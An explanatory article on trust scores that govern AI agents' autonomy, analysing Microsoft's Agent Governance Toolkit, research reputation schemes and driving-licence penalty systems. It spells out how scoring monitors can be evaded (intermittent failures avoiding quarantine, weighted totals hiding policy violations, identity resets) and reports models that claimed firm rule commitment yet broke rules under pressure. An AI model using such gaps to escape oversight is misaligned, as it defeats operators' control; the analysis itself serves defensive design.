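# Designing trust scores that rise and fall with an AI agent's observed behaviour

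## What a trust score for an AI agent does

A behavioural trust score is a number that rises when an AI agent behaves acceptably, falls when it does not, and determines how much the agent may do without supervision. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks with some independence, such as booking travel, editing code, moving money or handing parts of a job to other agents. Designers of agent systems are now borrowing the idea of basing freedom on past conduct, which licensing authorities have long applied through penalty points, lenders through credit files and online marketplaces through seller ratings.

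An operator usually issues an agent a credential, a digital document that lists what the agent may do, and the list stays the same until somebody rewrites it. Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, a draft submitted to the body that standardises internet protocols, compares an agent that went into service yesterday with one that has completed 200 logged sessions over three months, stated its confidence accurately and asked for human help at sensible moments. Both hold the same credential, so the authorisation system treats them alike. An agent whose work deteriorates therefore keeps its authority until someone happens to review it, and a reliable agent stays under the restrictions that a cautious issuer chose before the agent had a record. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how trust and permission diverge in language-model agents, calls permissions fixed in advance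 hazardous because the behaviour of such agents is partly random.

Any scheme that bases an AI agent's authority on its behaviour needs three parts: judged observations of that behaviour, a rule that turns them into a number, and decisions that depend on the number.

### Who observes and who judges

An agent's own account of itself is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is close to worthless. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested three openly available models on workplace dilemmas from 12 regulated fields. They first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and the answers in every run expressed strong or absolute commitment to the rules. Under pressure, the same models broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. A score based on the stated commitments would have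 given all three models the same perfect record.

The alternatives are an external judge, often another language model, and a mechanical check against a known right answer. Mechanical checks are more dependable, but they only cover conduct that somebody can write a precise rule for, such as opening a forbidden file. Model judges cover more, but sometimes can't reach a verdict. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, this happened in 80 of 5,760 runs, 60 of them from a single model, and the experimenters left all 80 out of the compliance rates. An operator who keeps a live score also has to decide whether an unclear action counts as good, bad or nothing, and that decision can favour one agent over another.

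Sato's draft restricts the evidence to a signed log of actions that the agent cannot edit. Somebody still has to decide which entries count as misconduct.

### From observations to a number

Update rules fall into three families. A threshold counter counts bad events and triggers a response when the count reaches a fixed limit. A moving average, like other decaying scores, mixes new results into the old score so that older results gradually count for less. A Bayesian score uses the agent's record to estimate the probability that its next action will be acceptable, and the estimate becomes more certain as evidence accumulates.

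Two agents with the same score can deserve different treatment. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an economic model of reputation among agents, separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind it. A score of 0.9 after ten jobs is much weaker grounds for trust than 0.9 after a thousand. A Bayesian score can include the amount of evidence, but a plain moving average loses it unless the operator also stores the number of observations.

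Formal rules of this sort predate today's agents by three decades. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, represented one artificial agent's trust in another as a number from −1 (complete distrust) up to, but not including, +1. Marsh excluded +1, arguing that blind trust involves no weighing of evidence and so is not trust. An agent cooperated when its trust exceeded a threshold that varied with the situation. In Marsh's simulations, agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. An agent raised its trust in its partner by 10% after both cooperated and cut it by 10% after the partner betrayed it.

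In one of these simulations, which bears directly on how agents regain trust, Marsh paired a suspicious agent with a partner that always cooperated. The suspicious agent averaged its trust over everything it remembered. With unlimited memory, it was still refusing to cooperate after 170 rounds. With a memory of ten interactions, it began cooperating after 127 rounds, and with a memory of one, after 22. The partner behaved identically each time, so the whole difference came from how long old estimates stayed in the average. Marsh also found a flaw in the percentage rule, under which a trust value that started below zero could never rise above zero, however well the other agent behaved.

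Language-model agents show a similar pattern without an explicit formula. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust as a drop in costly checking. The more capable models checked a teammate with a good record roughly 60–85% less when they could remember that record than when they could not. After a failure, their trust returned more slowly than it had first formed, and failures close together did more lasting damage than the same number spread out.

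### What the score controls

A trust score has no effect until somebody attaches consequences to it, and these can be all-or-nothing. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory store that several agents share, every agent starts at 1.0 and loses the right to write or delete once its score drops below 0.3. The largest single deduction is 0.03, and each deduction shrinks as the agent's history grows. The rule is therefore lenient, because an agent with no good marks in between would lose these rights only after 27 of the largest deductions.

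*Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) uses a moving average with harsher consequences. If an agent's score falls below a revocation limit, the system can blacklist the agent's key or confiscate a deposit of computing credits. *MiniRep* (2026), a method for combining the answers of several debating agents, gives an agent's answers less weight in later tasks after a detector flags it. The answers regain weight after the agent makes enough proposals without a flag.

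Scores can also help decide which agent gets a task and what it may do. Sato suggests giving irreversible tasks to the agent with the best record of stopping to ask a human, and urgent routine tasks to the one that most often finishes. *SoK* rates each action on how much confidential data it could leak, how hard it would be to undo and how far the damage could spread, and allows it only if the agent's current trust is high enough for the worst of the three ratings. An agent with a middling score could then still read public files but no longer delete a database, which seems more sensible than switching it off over modest doubt.

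### Behaviour is separate from identity

Knowing who an agent is does not tell an operator how it will behave. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft for a proposed agent protocol, therefore gives each agent both a tier and a trust score. The tier records how strongly the agent's identity has been verified, for instance through proof of control of an internet domain. The trust score, from 0 to 1, records an assessment of its conduct. Hood notes that an agent in the top tier can score 0.30, while one whose affiliation nobody has verified can score 0.85.

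The draft suggests including the strength of an agent's identity evidence in the score alongside its behaviour, and Hood recommends that weak evidence should lower the total. Without the breakdown, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects misconduct or weak identity evidence. Hood also leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever uses the score, much as lenders set their own rules for credit scores, so a 0.7 has no fixed meaning across organisations.

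Verified identity still matters to a behavioural score, because a record deters misbehaviour only if the operator cannot easily abandon it and start again under a new name.

### What the record is a record of

An agent has several parts, and most of them can change while its name stays the same. Kang and colleagues describe it as a model, text that the operator supplies (role, memories, standing rules), and a protocol that sets the task and the format of the prompts. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, also list tools and guardrails (software checks around the model). A person or company is responsible for the agent, but *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) observes that the field still lacks a systematic way to bind the responsible user, the running code and the accountable party together.

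Sato's draft keeps the score under the agent's registered identity, which is risky because the registration can outlast the model that earned the score. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that a provider can silently swap the model behind an unchanged listing.

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of swapping an agent's model while keeping the operator's text and the protocol fixed. Gemma4-31B complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. Moving an agent from Gemma to GLM therefore roughly doubled its violation rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely statistically significant, and the difference between GLM and DeepSeek was not significant. These results come from multiple-choice dilemmas in one benchmark, so they support only the modest conclusion that some swaps make an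 old record misleading and that testing is needed to identify which ones. Keeping the operator's text did not ensure that good conduct survived a swap, since the same persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but had no measurable effect on the other two models.

A score would be slow to reveal the change between violation rates of about 3% and 6%. Over 20 actions, the expected number of violations is about 0.6 at the lower rate and 1.2 at the higher, a difference that chance easily hides. Even over 200 actions, the expected numbers are only about 6 and 12.

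Mittal proposes that when an agent's version changes, the earlier evidence should expire and the agent should be tested again. This is right for good records, but I think bad records are the harder case.

An operator whose agent has repeated violations would have an incentive to update it, because the update would also clear those violations. Discounting old successes while keeping old violations would remove that incentive, but it would also punish operators who updated their agents to fix the fault.

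How an agent behaves in one kind of work is also weak evidence of how it will behave in another. Marsh gave the example of trusting a brother to drive to the airport but not to fly the plane. Sato recommends separate records for types of work that demand different behaviour.

### Four questions and two test records

Four questions bring out the differences between schemes, whether they score software, drivers, borrowers or sellers.

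- How does an agent lose trust? The answer covers which events count, how heavily, and whether one grave act is enough.
- How does it regain trust? Good conduct may repair a score, or the mere passage of time, or some mixture.
- What violation rate does the rule tolerate? The tolerated violation rate is the highest steady share of violations that an agent can commit without its score crossing the limit.
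- Who may restore trust? Restoration means any act or rule that gives back trust or authority after a loss, and the power may lie with a formula, the operator or an independent reviewer.

Two fixed behaviour records allow the answers to be compared numerically. The single-lapse record has 100 acceptable actions, one violation, then 100 more acceptable actions. It tests how much a rule lowers the score after an isolated violation and how long the effect lasts. The steady-violator record has one violation in every ten actions, indefinitely. It tests whether a rule ever detects an agent that misbehaves regularly but not often. All violations in both records are equally serious.

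Marsh's percentages, which raise and lower trust in equal steps, are extremely forgiving. Suppose that trust starts at 0.5 and is capped just below 1, and that the other agent keeps cooperating. On the single-lapse record, trust reaches the cap within the first ten actions, drops to about 0.9 at the violation, and is back at the cap two actions later. The steady violator does almost as well. Nine acceptable actions more than make up for each violation, so trust climbs to the cap and then dips to about 0.9 once in every ten actions. Trust stops growing only when violations make up about 47% of all actions.

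Both records are based on the assumption that the judge classifies every action correctly. Real judges make two kinds of error. A false positive is an acceptable action that the judge marks as a violation. Sato gives the example of an agent that has to reverse its decision because of bad weather or another company's system failure, and suggests letting humans exempt such events from the score. A false negative is a violation that the judge misses. Mittal describes a related problem in judging competence. An agent can return a fluent, well-formed answer that is wrong, with no error message or sign of doubt, and the error goes unnoticed unless somebody checks the content.

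Even a small error rate can produce more false violations than real ones. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of acceptable actions and misses half of all violations would add about four false violations, on average, to the single-lapse record, and would have an even chance of missing the real one. It would record a violation rate of 6.8% for the steady violator, whose true rate is 10%, and 2% for a faultless agent. A judge may also miss violations systematically. If it always overlooks one kind, an agent that commits only that kind keeps a clean record under any update rule.

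## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: failure counters and moving averages

Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 as seven open-source packages that check what AI agents do while they run. The toolkit plugs into existing agent frameworks, such as LangChain and CrewAI, so developers do not have to rewrite their agents' code. AgentMesh, the part that handles trust between agents, contains both threshold counters and moving averages. The numbers below are defaults, and operators can change most of them.

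### Three counters and a 15-minute quarantine

AgentMesh includes a monitor that puts an agent in quarantine, a temporary isolation from other agents and tools, when one of three counts gets too high. Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for developers, gives these limits:

- 20 failed tool calls in a row, where a tool call is a request to run some function, such as reading a file. Any success sets the count back to zero.
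- Ten capability denials, meaning refused attempts to use something that the agent has no permission for. Successes do not reduce this count.
- More than 100 tool calls in 60 seconds.

Quarantine ends after 15 minutes, or earlier if somebody calls the release function. In Microsoft's technical specification *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), either kind of release also resets the failure and denial counts to zero.

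The failure counter misses agents that fail often but not continuously. An agent that fails 19 times, succeeds once and then repeats the pattern has a failure rate of 95% and never enters quarantine. The monitor keeps one count per agent, not one per tool, so a trivial success such as a file read cancels a run of failed database writes. An agent can also avoid quarantine by chance. If each call independently has a 50% chance of failing, it takes about 2.1 million calls on average before 20 failures occur in a row. At a 90% failure rate, it takes about 72. The counter can detect an agent that is stuck or has lost its connection to a service, but it detects misconduct poorly.

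The denial counter has the opposite fault. It never falls while the agent works, so any agent that runs for long enough will reach ten denials. An honest agent that asks for something off-limits once in every 1,000 actions, perhaps because its instructions were ambiguous, would be quarantined after about 10,000 actions, however well it behaved in between. Driving-licence schemes avoid this by letting points expire after a fixed time.

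On the single-lapse record, neither counter reaches its limit. The steady violator also stays under both limits if its violations are failed calls, because the failure count never exceeds one. If its violations are denials, it enters quarantine at its hundredth action and returns 15 minutes later with a count of zero. Faster agents lose a larger share of their time to quarantine. At one action per second, the agent works for 100 seconds and waits for 900, losing 90% of its time, while at one action per minute it loses only about 13%.

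The limit on calls per minute measures an agent's speed rather than its conduct, and it conflicts with another default. The toolkit's separate rate limiter allows each agent an initial burst of 20 calls and then 10 calls per second. An agent working at that permitted pace would pass 100 calls, and enter quarantine, in about eight seconds.

Quarantine does not lower an agent's trust score by itself. Microsoft keeps the monitor separate from the scoring engine, and developers have to write the code that connects them. When a policy rule blocks an action in the tutorial's complete example, the code records the denial in the audit log but does not report it to the denial counter or the scoring engine. In a system built on that example, an agent could repeatedly attempt forbidden actions without any effect on its score.

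### A score that remembers about 20 actions

The scoring engine keeps a moving average for each of five aspects of an agent's conduct. Whenever a new result arrives, it applies this formula:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × result

The result is 1 if the agent behaved well, 0 if it did not, and somewhere in between for partial violations. Each update moves the score a tenth of the way towards the latest result.

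On the single-lapse record, the first 100 acceptable actions bring the score to 1.00, and the violation lowers it to 0.90. It recovers to 0.95 after seven acceptable actions and to 0.99 after 22. The steady violator's score settles into a cycle in which each violation lowers it from about 0.94 to 0.85 and the next nine acceptable actions raise it back to 0.94.

Loss and recovery are symmetric, because each result moves the score a tenth of the way towards 0 or 1. When an agent's score is near 1, a violation lowers it far more than another success would raise it. A score near 0 rises just as fast as a score near 1 falls. Even after a year of uninterrupted misbehaviour, an agent needs only 22 acceptable actions to reach 0.90, since the last 22 results always carry about 90% of the weight. The engine stores the number of good and bad results it has received, but these counts do not affect the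 score.

When violations occur at regular intervals, the score averages one minus the violation rate. An operator who sets a limit of 0.7 on one of these scores therefore tolerates a violation rate of a little under 30%.

### How a weighted sum hides misconduct

The toolkit combines the five scores, which Microsoft calls dimensions, into a total between 0 and 1,000. A second Microsoft specification, *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), weights policy compliance and security at 25% each, output quality at 20%, and resource efficiency and collaboration at 15% each. A new agent starts at 500.

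An agent is "trusted" from a score of 700 and a "verified partner" from 900. The lower tiers differ between documents. "Standard" begins at 400 in the tutorial but at 500 in both specifications, and "probationary" begins at 200 or 300, depending on the document. The engine revokes agents that score below 300. Microsoft's example policy forbids agents below 700 to write data, and by default an agent needs a score of 700 before other agents will accept it as a trusted peer.

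An agent that fails every policy check and gets full marks for everything else scores 1,000 × (0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1) = 750, which puts it in the "trusted" tier. If it also fails every security check, it still scores 500, the same as a new agent. A single policy violation can never lower the score by more than 25 points.

Policy violations alone cannot get a new agent revoked. If the other four dimensions stay at their midpoint of 0.5, the score of an agent that only breaks policies falls towards 375 and never reaches the revocation threshold of 300.

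A new agent can also raise its score quickly. According to Microsoft's tutorial, each successful task sends the engine two good results, one for output quality and one for policy compliance. With the other three dimensions at 0.5, the total after *n* successful tasks is 725 − 225 × 0.9ⁿ. This passes 700 at the 21st task, so 21 easy tasks are enough to give an agent the right to write data under the example policy.

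Counting every finished task as evidence of compliance seems to me the more serious mistake, because an agent can finish a task by ignoring a rule that stood in its way. An agent that completes every task but breaks one policy each time has a compliance score that hovers around 0.5 and a quality score that approaches 1. Its total settles at about 600, which is 100 points above a newcomer with no violations.

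### What the published code does

Microsoft publishes AgentMesh in several programming languages. The Rust version of the scoring engine, *reward_support.rs*, uses the same moving average but replaces the documented weights with a plain mean of the dimensions that have received at least one result, which changes the totals considerably. Its revocation threshold is also 200 instead of 300.

| Agent's behaviour | Documented weights | Rust code |
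|---|---|---|
| Fails every policy check, full marks elsewhere | 750 | 800 |
| Fails every policy and security check, full marks elsewhere | 500 | 600 |
| Steady violator of policy, full marks elsewhere | 962–985 | 969–988 |
| New agent: successful tasks needed to reach 700 | 21 | 5 |
| New agent that only breaks policies | Sinks towards 375, never revoked | Revoked after 9 violations |

The Rust version is stricter in the last case because it has no untouched dimensions to raise the total, but otherwise it makes both faults worse. A new agent that receives good results for quality and compliance becomes "trusted" after five tasks and a "verified partner" after 16. Microsoft's example policy lets verified partners do anything, and applies that rule first. Under either version, the steady violator would qualify if its other scores were perfect.

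The Rust engine has no override for severe events. The specification gives each result an importance weight, but the code sets every weight to 1 and doesn't use it in the calculation. A caller can report a minor incident as a partial violation, for example with a result of 0.5, but the theft of a customer database counts as no more than one ordinary violation.

Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.1.0* also has a simpler scorer with no averaging, which adds 10 points for a success and subtracts 50 for a failure. The steady violator, which fails once in every ten actions, still gains 40 points over those ten actions until it reaches the maximum of 1,000. Losses outweigh gains, and the score falls towards zero, only when more than one action in six (about 17%) fails.

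This simpler scorer also cuts the score by 5% for every hour that passes, which heavily penalises agents that work infrequently. An agent that completes one task per hour without failure levels off at around 200, where the hourly loss equals the 10 points it gains. The scorer requires 500 to count an agent as trusted. Microsoft still labels the Rust package a public preview in *agentmesh 4.0.0*, so these details may change.

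### Penalties for idleness and for bad company

Another component, the network trust engine, keeps its own scores on the same scale. It subtracts 2 points for every hour since an agent's last good result, down to a minimum of 100. An unused agent with a score of 500 falls to 300 in just over four days. This decay makes some sense because old evidence becomes less reliable, but the agent has done nothing wrong. The decay also only lowers scores, whereas decay towards a neutral baseline would raise low ones.

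The engine also penalises other agents for an agent's violation. Each violation gets a severity rating from 0 to 1, and the offender loses 100 points multiplied by that rating. Agents that have worked with the offender lose a share of that amount, which grows with the number of interactions, up to a limit at 100 interactions. Under the formula in Microsoft's 2026 specification, a close partner loses 15 points for the most severe violation, and a close partner of that partner loses 7.5. In the Rust version, a close partner loses 30 points and the penalty spreads no further.

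Shared penalties make sense if misbehaviour spreads between agents, as when one agent passes malicious instructions to another. But they also punish agents that refused to take part. An agent that coordinates many others would receive a share of every penalty in its team, and an attacker with a few disposable agents could lower a rival's score by having them work with it and then misbehave.

This engine is the strictest part of the toolkit because a good result adds only 5 points. If each violation has a severity of 0.5, the steady violator gains 45 points and loses 50 in every ten actions. Starting from 500, it drops below 300 after about 400 actions. The single-lapse agent loses 50 points and regains them in ten actions.

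An operator who installs the toolkit must therefore choose which of several scores controls an agent's permissions. The steady violator can be a verified partner in one engine while approaching revocation in another.

### Who can restore an agent

Agents usually recover without human intervention, because quarantine ends by itself and good results raise a score automatically. The 2026 specification also allows for suspension, which an operator can lift, and revocation, after which the identity must never become active again. However, the toolkit keeps a separate revocation list, whose entries can be removed or set to expire.

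Lifting a suspension requires an explicit override only if the recorded reason contains the word "security". This test is fragile, because the reason in the tutorial's own example is an investigation for data exfiltration (copying data out without permission), and lifting that suspension would need no override. The specification has no rule about who may approve an override.

Starting again under a new identity may be easier than either. Every newcomer gets 500 points, so resetting helps any agent whose score has fallen below that. Each identity needs a human sponsor's email address, but the minimum check is that the address contains an @ sign. Microsoft does block one route. When an agent creates another, it can set a ceiling on the new agent's score, and that ceiling can't be higher than its own.

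### Two research designs

In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a plain moving average to help decide which agent gets a task. After each task, the agent receives a score for quality and punctuality, which the system averages into the agent's reputation. Candidates for the next task then compete on a weighted sum of skill and reputation, minus a penalty for their current workload. They report that completion rates improved steadily in 50-round simulations with GPT-4 agents.

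Qi and colleagues present the moving average as a way for agents to recover from past errors, but recovery depends on getting work. Their algorithm gives each task to the candidate with the highest chance of selection, and an agent's reputation changes only when it completes a task. An agent that falls behind equally skilled rivals could therefore wait a long time, until they are too busy, for a chance to improve. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a random draw in which better candidates have better odds. That would be fairer to an agent with a poor record, but it would mean sometimes giving that agent a task.

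Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, have agents rate one another's work, and they give more weight to ratings from agents with a high reputation. If an agent's rating reaches a threshold set for the task, its reputation rises, and otherwise it falls. The rules have separate rates for gain and loss:

- gain: new reputation = old + gain rate × rating × (1 − old)
- loss: new reputation = old − loss rate × rating × old

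Lou and colleagues write that worse work should bring a larger penalty, but under the second formula as printed, an agent with a rating of 0 loses nothing, while one that narrowly misses the threshold loses the most. Using (1 − rating) in the formula would fix this. The formula for selecting agents seems to have a similar error, since it adds an agent's cost where it should presumably subtract it. In the experiments, the system had lower costs than its rivals, so the software probably does not follow the printed formulas.

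Both rates are 0.1 by default. With these defaults, the corrected formula and ratings of either 0 or 1, DRF gives the same results as the toolkit's moving average. Separate rates help only if the operator sets them to different values. With a loss rate of 0.5, the violation in the single-lapse record would lower the score from 1.00 to 0.50, and the steady violator's score would move between 0.38 and 0.76.

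Lou and colleagues tested DRF with teams of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running the model DeepSeek-R1. To vary the agents' ability, they instructed some to give precise answers and others to give mostly wrong ones. Over 30 programming problems, the reputations of strong agents rose, those of weak agents fell and those of middling agents fluctuated. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, DRF solved 84.3%, 86.5% and 92.9% of problems with the three team sizes. The best competing system, DyLAN, solved 80.2%, 83.1% and 88.3%. On logic puzzles, DRF beat DyLAN by 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points.

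These results show that peer ratings can identify the competent members of a team, but are weak evidence about misconduct. The "malicious" agents gave bad answers from the start, and none built up a good reputation before misusing it. That matters because Lou and colleagues exempt agents above 0.9 from further reputation checks, and an agent starting at 0.5 reaches that level after 16 perfect ratings. Their pseudocode still updates the scores of exempt agents, so the exemption may apply only to selecting agents for a task.

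### Minimum scores and rules for grave acts

The simplest way to fix the weighted-sum fault is to require a minimum score in each important dimension as well as a minimum total. An agent with zero policy compliance would then fail, whatever its other scores.

A good minimum score is hard to find with the toolkit's fast average. The steady violator always passes at 0.80, and at 0.85 it fails for just one action in every ten. A slower average works much better. If each new result had a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.1, a single violation would lower a perfect score to 0.98, while the steady violator would settle between 0.89 and 0.91. A minimum of 0.95 would then pass the agent with a single violation and fail the steady violator at its fourth. Recovering from zero to 0.95 would take 149 acceptable actions, compared with 29 under the faster average. The judge would also have to be accurate, because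 if it wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable actions, even a faultless agent would average only 0.98.

Operators can already write such a minimum as a policy rule in Microsoft's toolkit, but the rule must come before the one that allows verified partners to do anything. The toolkit also skips any rule if the information it needs is missing. The tutorial describes this as a safe default, which is true of rules that grant permission, but a rule that denies permission would have no effect when the compliance score was unavailable.

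The software company Nomotic uses a related approach, described in its product documentation, *Dynamic Trust*. A single dimension can veto an action, which then lowers the agent's trust score for that dimension specifically. A violation lowers trust five times as much as a success raises it. Nomotic justifies this ratio by arguing that one serious violation can do more harm than fifty successful actions prevent, but that argument supports a much higher ratio, or treating serious violations separately.

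Minimum scores react too slowly to a single grave act. If an agent with perfect scores copies a customer database to an outside server, its security score falls to 0.90 and its total to 975. Even the network trust engine, which takes severity into account, would lower the agent's score only from 1,000 to 900, and the agent would still be a verified partner. An operator needs a rule that bypasses the average, such as immediate suspension until a person has reviewed the case. One mistaken flag would then stop an honest agent, so such rules are best limited to acts that software can verify mechanically, such as a transfer to a forbidden address.

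## Driving-licence penalty points: how people behave near a limit

Under a penalty-point scheme, each traffic offence adds points to a driver's record, old points expire, and a driver whose total reaches the limit loses their licence. Authorities have kept these records on millions of drivers for decades, so economists can measure how people behave as they approach the limit.

### How drivers lose and regain points

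In Britain, a driving offence can add between 1 and 11 points to a licence. The government's list, *Penalty points (endorsements)*, gives 3 points for running a red light, 3 to 6 for speeding, 6 to 8 for driving uninsured and 10 for being in charge of a vehicle while over the alcohol limit. According to the Sentencing Council's *Driving disqualification*, the guideline for courts in England and Wales, a driver who gets 12 points within three years normally loses the licence for at least six months. The minimum rises to a year if the driver has had one ban in the previous three years, and to two years after two or more. Some offences bring a ban even for a driver with no points, and for dangerous driving that ban is at least 12 months.

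A court can spare a driver who reaches 12 points from a ban, mainly on grounds of "exceptional hardship". The driver has to prove the hardship, losing a job is not enough in itself, and the driver cannot rely on the same circumstances twice within three years. Cycling UK's *"Exceptional Hardship" loophole lets one in five drivers escape ban* counts 83,581 drivers who avoided a ban between 2011 and 2020. The charity's figure of almost one in five is rough, because it compares those cases with bans from a shorter period.

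France deducts points from a full balance of 12 instead of adding them up, and drivers regain points by avoiding offences. According to Service-Public's official guide, *Recovery of driving license points*, a single lost point returns after six months. Larger losses return after two years, or three if any of the offences was serious, such as running a red light. A new offence restarts the waiting period. In one of the guide's examples, a driver who pays a fine on 2 January 2021 is due to regain a full balance three years later, but a minor offence settled in January 2022 postpones this to January 2025.

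French drivers can also regain up to four points a year by taking a road safety course, as long as they have not reached zero. At zero they lose the right to drive and must pass a medical check and at least the theory test to get it back.

Both countries are stricter with beginners. New French drivers start with six points, and new British drivers lose their licence if they collect six within two years of passing the test. Microsoft's toolkit applies the same counter limits to new and established agents.

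### Do drivers become more careful?

Bad drivers collect more points, so comparing drivers who have many points with drivers who have none reveals little about deterrence. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues, 2011) tests how the risk of another violation changes as points accumulate. If the limit affected nobody, that risk should keep rising, so a fall at high totals would be evidence of caution.

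Dionne and colleagues followed about 40,000 drivers in Quebec, where the limit is 15 points (12 before 1990) and the points for each offence expire after two years. The risk of committing a violation rose up to seven points, when drivers were 2.65 times as likely to commit one as drivers with no points. At nine points, the risk was 19% lower than at seven. The deterrent effect is probably larger, since drivers with nine points are likely to be worse drivers to begin with. However, fewer than 2% of drivers had more than seven points, and accident risk kept rising up to ten. They suggest that some drivers near the limit may simply have watched for radars. The accident data also include crashes that were not the driver's fault, which would hide part of any improvement in driving.

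*Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety due to the Demerit Point System* (Chandler, 2012) tested whether Quebec drivers become less careful when points expire. It used the records of almost three million drivers to compare those with the same number of points, some of whom were about to have three removed. Among drivers with 10 points, 12.2% of those whose points expired committed a violation in the following two months, against 8.1% of the others. At 14 points, the figures were 10.7% and 5.9%. Drivers who kept their points, and so stayed near the limit, were thus 34% to 45% less likely to commit a violation. Below nine points, expiry did not make drivers less careful.

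A similar gap appeared in the two months before the points expired. Chandler attributes this to drivers anticipating the change, but a lasting difference between the two groups would produce the same pattern. Chandler's best argument against that alternative is that a difference such as seasonal driving habits should appear at every points total, and the gap is absent at low totals.

Anticipation would still be risky for a driver with 14 points, who remains one offence away from a ban. Quebec reduces that risk by adding points on the date of conviction. Drivers who would lose their licence at their next conviction delayed that conviction by three to four months on average, which gave old points time to expire. British courts compare the dates of the offences themselves, so delaying the hearing does not help.

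*How Effective Are Non‐Monetary Instruments for Safe Driving?* (Abay, 2018) studied the introduction of penalty points in Denmark using records that follow individual drivers over time, which controls for lasting differences between drivers. Drivers caught in an unusually bad year tend to do better the next year even without points, but offences from before the reform carried no points and can serve as a baseline for that improvement. Drivers with at least one point reduced their offences by 9% to 34%, and those with more points reduced them more.

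*Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies* (Abay and Kahsay, 2018) found that the improvement faded two years after the reform and was confined to the type of offence that had earned the points, while a conditional suspension of the licence had a lasting effect. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, describes a review of 24 studies in *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems*. Crashes, deaths and injuries fell by 15% to 20% at first, but no effect was evident after 18 months. SWOV expects such short-lived effects where drivers are unlikely to be caught.

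### Why restoring points can strengthen incentives

Bourgeon and Picard (2007), in *Point-record driving licence and road safety*, analyse point schemes as having two purposes. They deter normal drivers, who weigh the consequences of an offence, and they take reckless drivers, who do not, off the road. In the model, a normal driver chooses between careful and careless driving. Dionne and colleagues extend it to any level of effort. A driver with *n* points chooses the effort *e* that minimises

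e + λ(e) × (f + uₙ − uₙ₊₁)

Here λ(e) is the rate of recorded violations, which falls as effort rises, *f* is the fine, and uₙ is the value to the driver of holding a licence with *n* points on it. The part in brackets is the full cost of one more violation. If points never expire, that cost grows with every point, because the driver gets closer to losing the licence. For drivers with more than seven points, Dionne and colleagues estimate uₙ − uₙ₊₁ at $120 to $195 if drivers discount the future at 3% a year, which is about the same as the average fine ($130). At 6% it falls to between $41 and $56, so a driver who cares less about the future has much less reason to be careful.

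Bourgeon and Picard also ask whether drivers should be able to redeem points, and treat redemption partly as a way to tell normal drivers from reckless ones. A simple calculation shows why the waiting period matters. Suppose a driver is one offence away from a ban, and their record is wiped after a fixed time without an offence. Suppose also that careful driving leads to 0.1 recorded offences a year and careless driving to 0.5.

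| Waiting period | Chance of a clean record if careful | If careless |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98% | 88% |
| 4 years | 67% | 14% |
| 20 years | 14% | Almost 0% |

Careful driving helps most when the wait is about four years, where it raises the chance of recovery by 53 percentage points. It makes little difference when the wait is three months, because even careless drivers usually recover. If the wait is 20 years, careful drivers usually fail too, and care mostly postpones the ban. The best wait would be shorter for drivers who put little value on distant rewards.

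How points expire also affects when drivers are most careful. In Quebec, the points for each offence expire on a fixed date, and the model predicts that drivers take less care as that date approaches. French drivers have more reason to be careful near the end of their three-year wait, because a new offence in the 35th month would restart it.

### How many violations a sliding window allows

A sliding window counts only the violations in the most recent period, such as the last three years. If the limit is *L* points and each violation adds *p* points, the tolerated violation rate is ⌈L/p⌉ − 1 violations per window, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A driver can continue at that rate indefinitely. For example, a British driver can be caught running a red light about once a year for life without reaching 12 points.

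Real offences are rarely so evenly spaced. If a driver's recorded offences occur at random and average one a year, the chance of four or more in any given three-year period is about 35%. But undetected offences add no points. If police and cameras catch one red-light offence in 50, one recorded offence a year represents about 50 actual ones.

For an AI agent, the window can be a number of actions instead of a period of time. A counter that suspends an agent at its fourth violation within the last 100 actions allows a violation rate of 3%. On the single-lapse record, the count never exceeds one and returns to zero 100 actions after the violation. The steady violator reaches the limit at action 40. With a window of only 30 actions, the same limit would never stop it, because no 30 consecutive actions contain more than three of its violations. The denial counter in Microsoft's toolkit has no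 window, so the violation rate it allows in the long run is zero.

### Severity, longer windows and earlier sanctions

Designers can give serious violations more points so that an agent reaches the limit after fewer of them. If agents are suspended at 12 points, an agent could commit three 3-point violations per window without being suspended, but only one 6-point violation. A 12-point violation would bring immediate suspension.

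A longer window with the same limit lowers the tolerated rate of violations, but it also includes more of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable actions, a faultless agent has a 14% chance of at least four flags in a given 100 actions. Over 1,000 actions it would average 20 flags, so a limit of four would almost always suspend it. Raising the limit along with the window works better. A limit of 31 violations in 1,000 actions still tolerates a rate of about 3%, but a faultless agent has only about a 1% chance of reaching it in a given 1,000. The response is slower, since the steady violator would continue until action 310 instead of action 40.

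Milder sanctions before the limit can encourage drivers to take care earlier. Quebec sends drivers a warning letter at seven points, and in both Quebec studies drivers begin to drive more carefully near that total. The letter may explain part of the effect, especially as drivers may not know their totals until it arrives.

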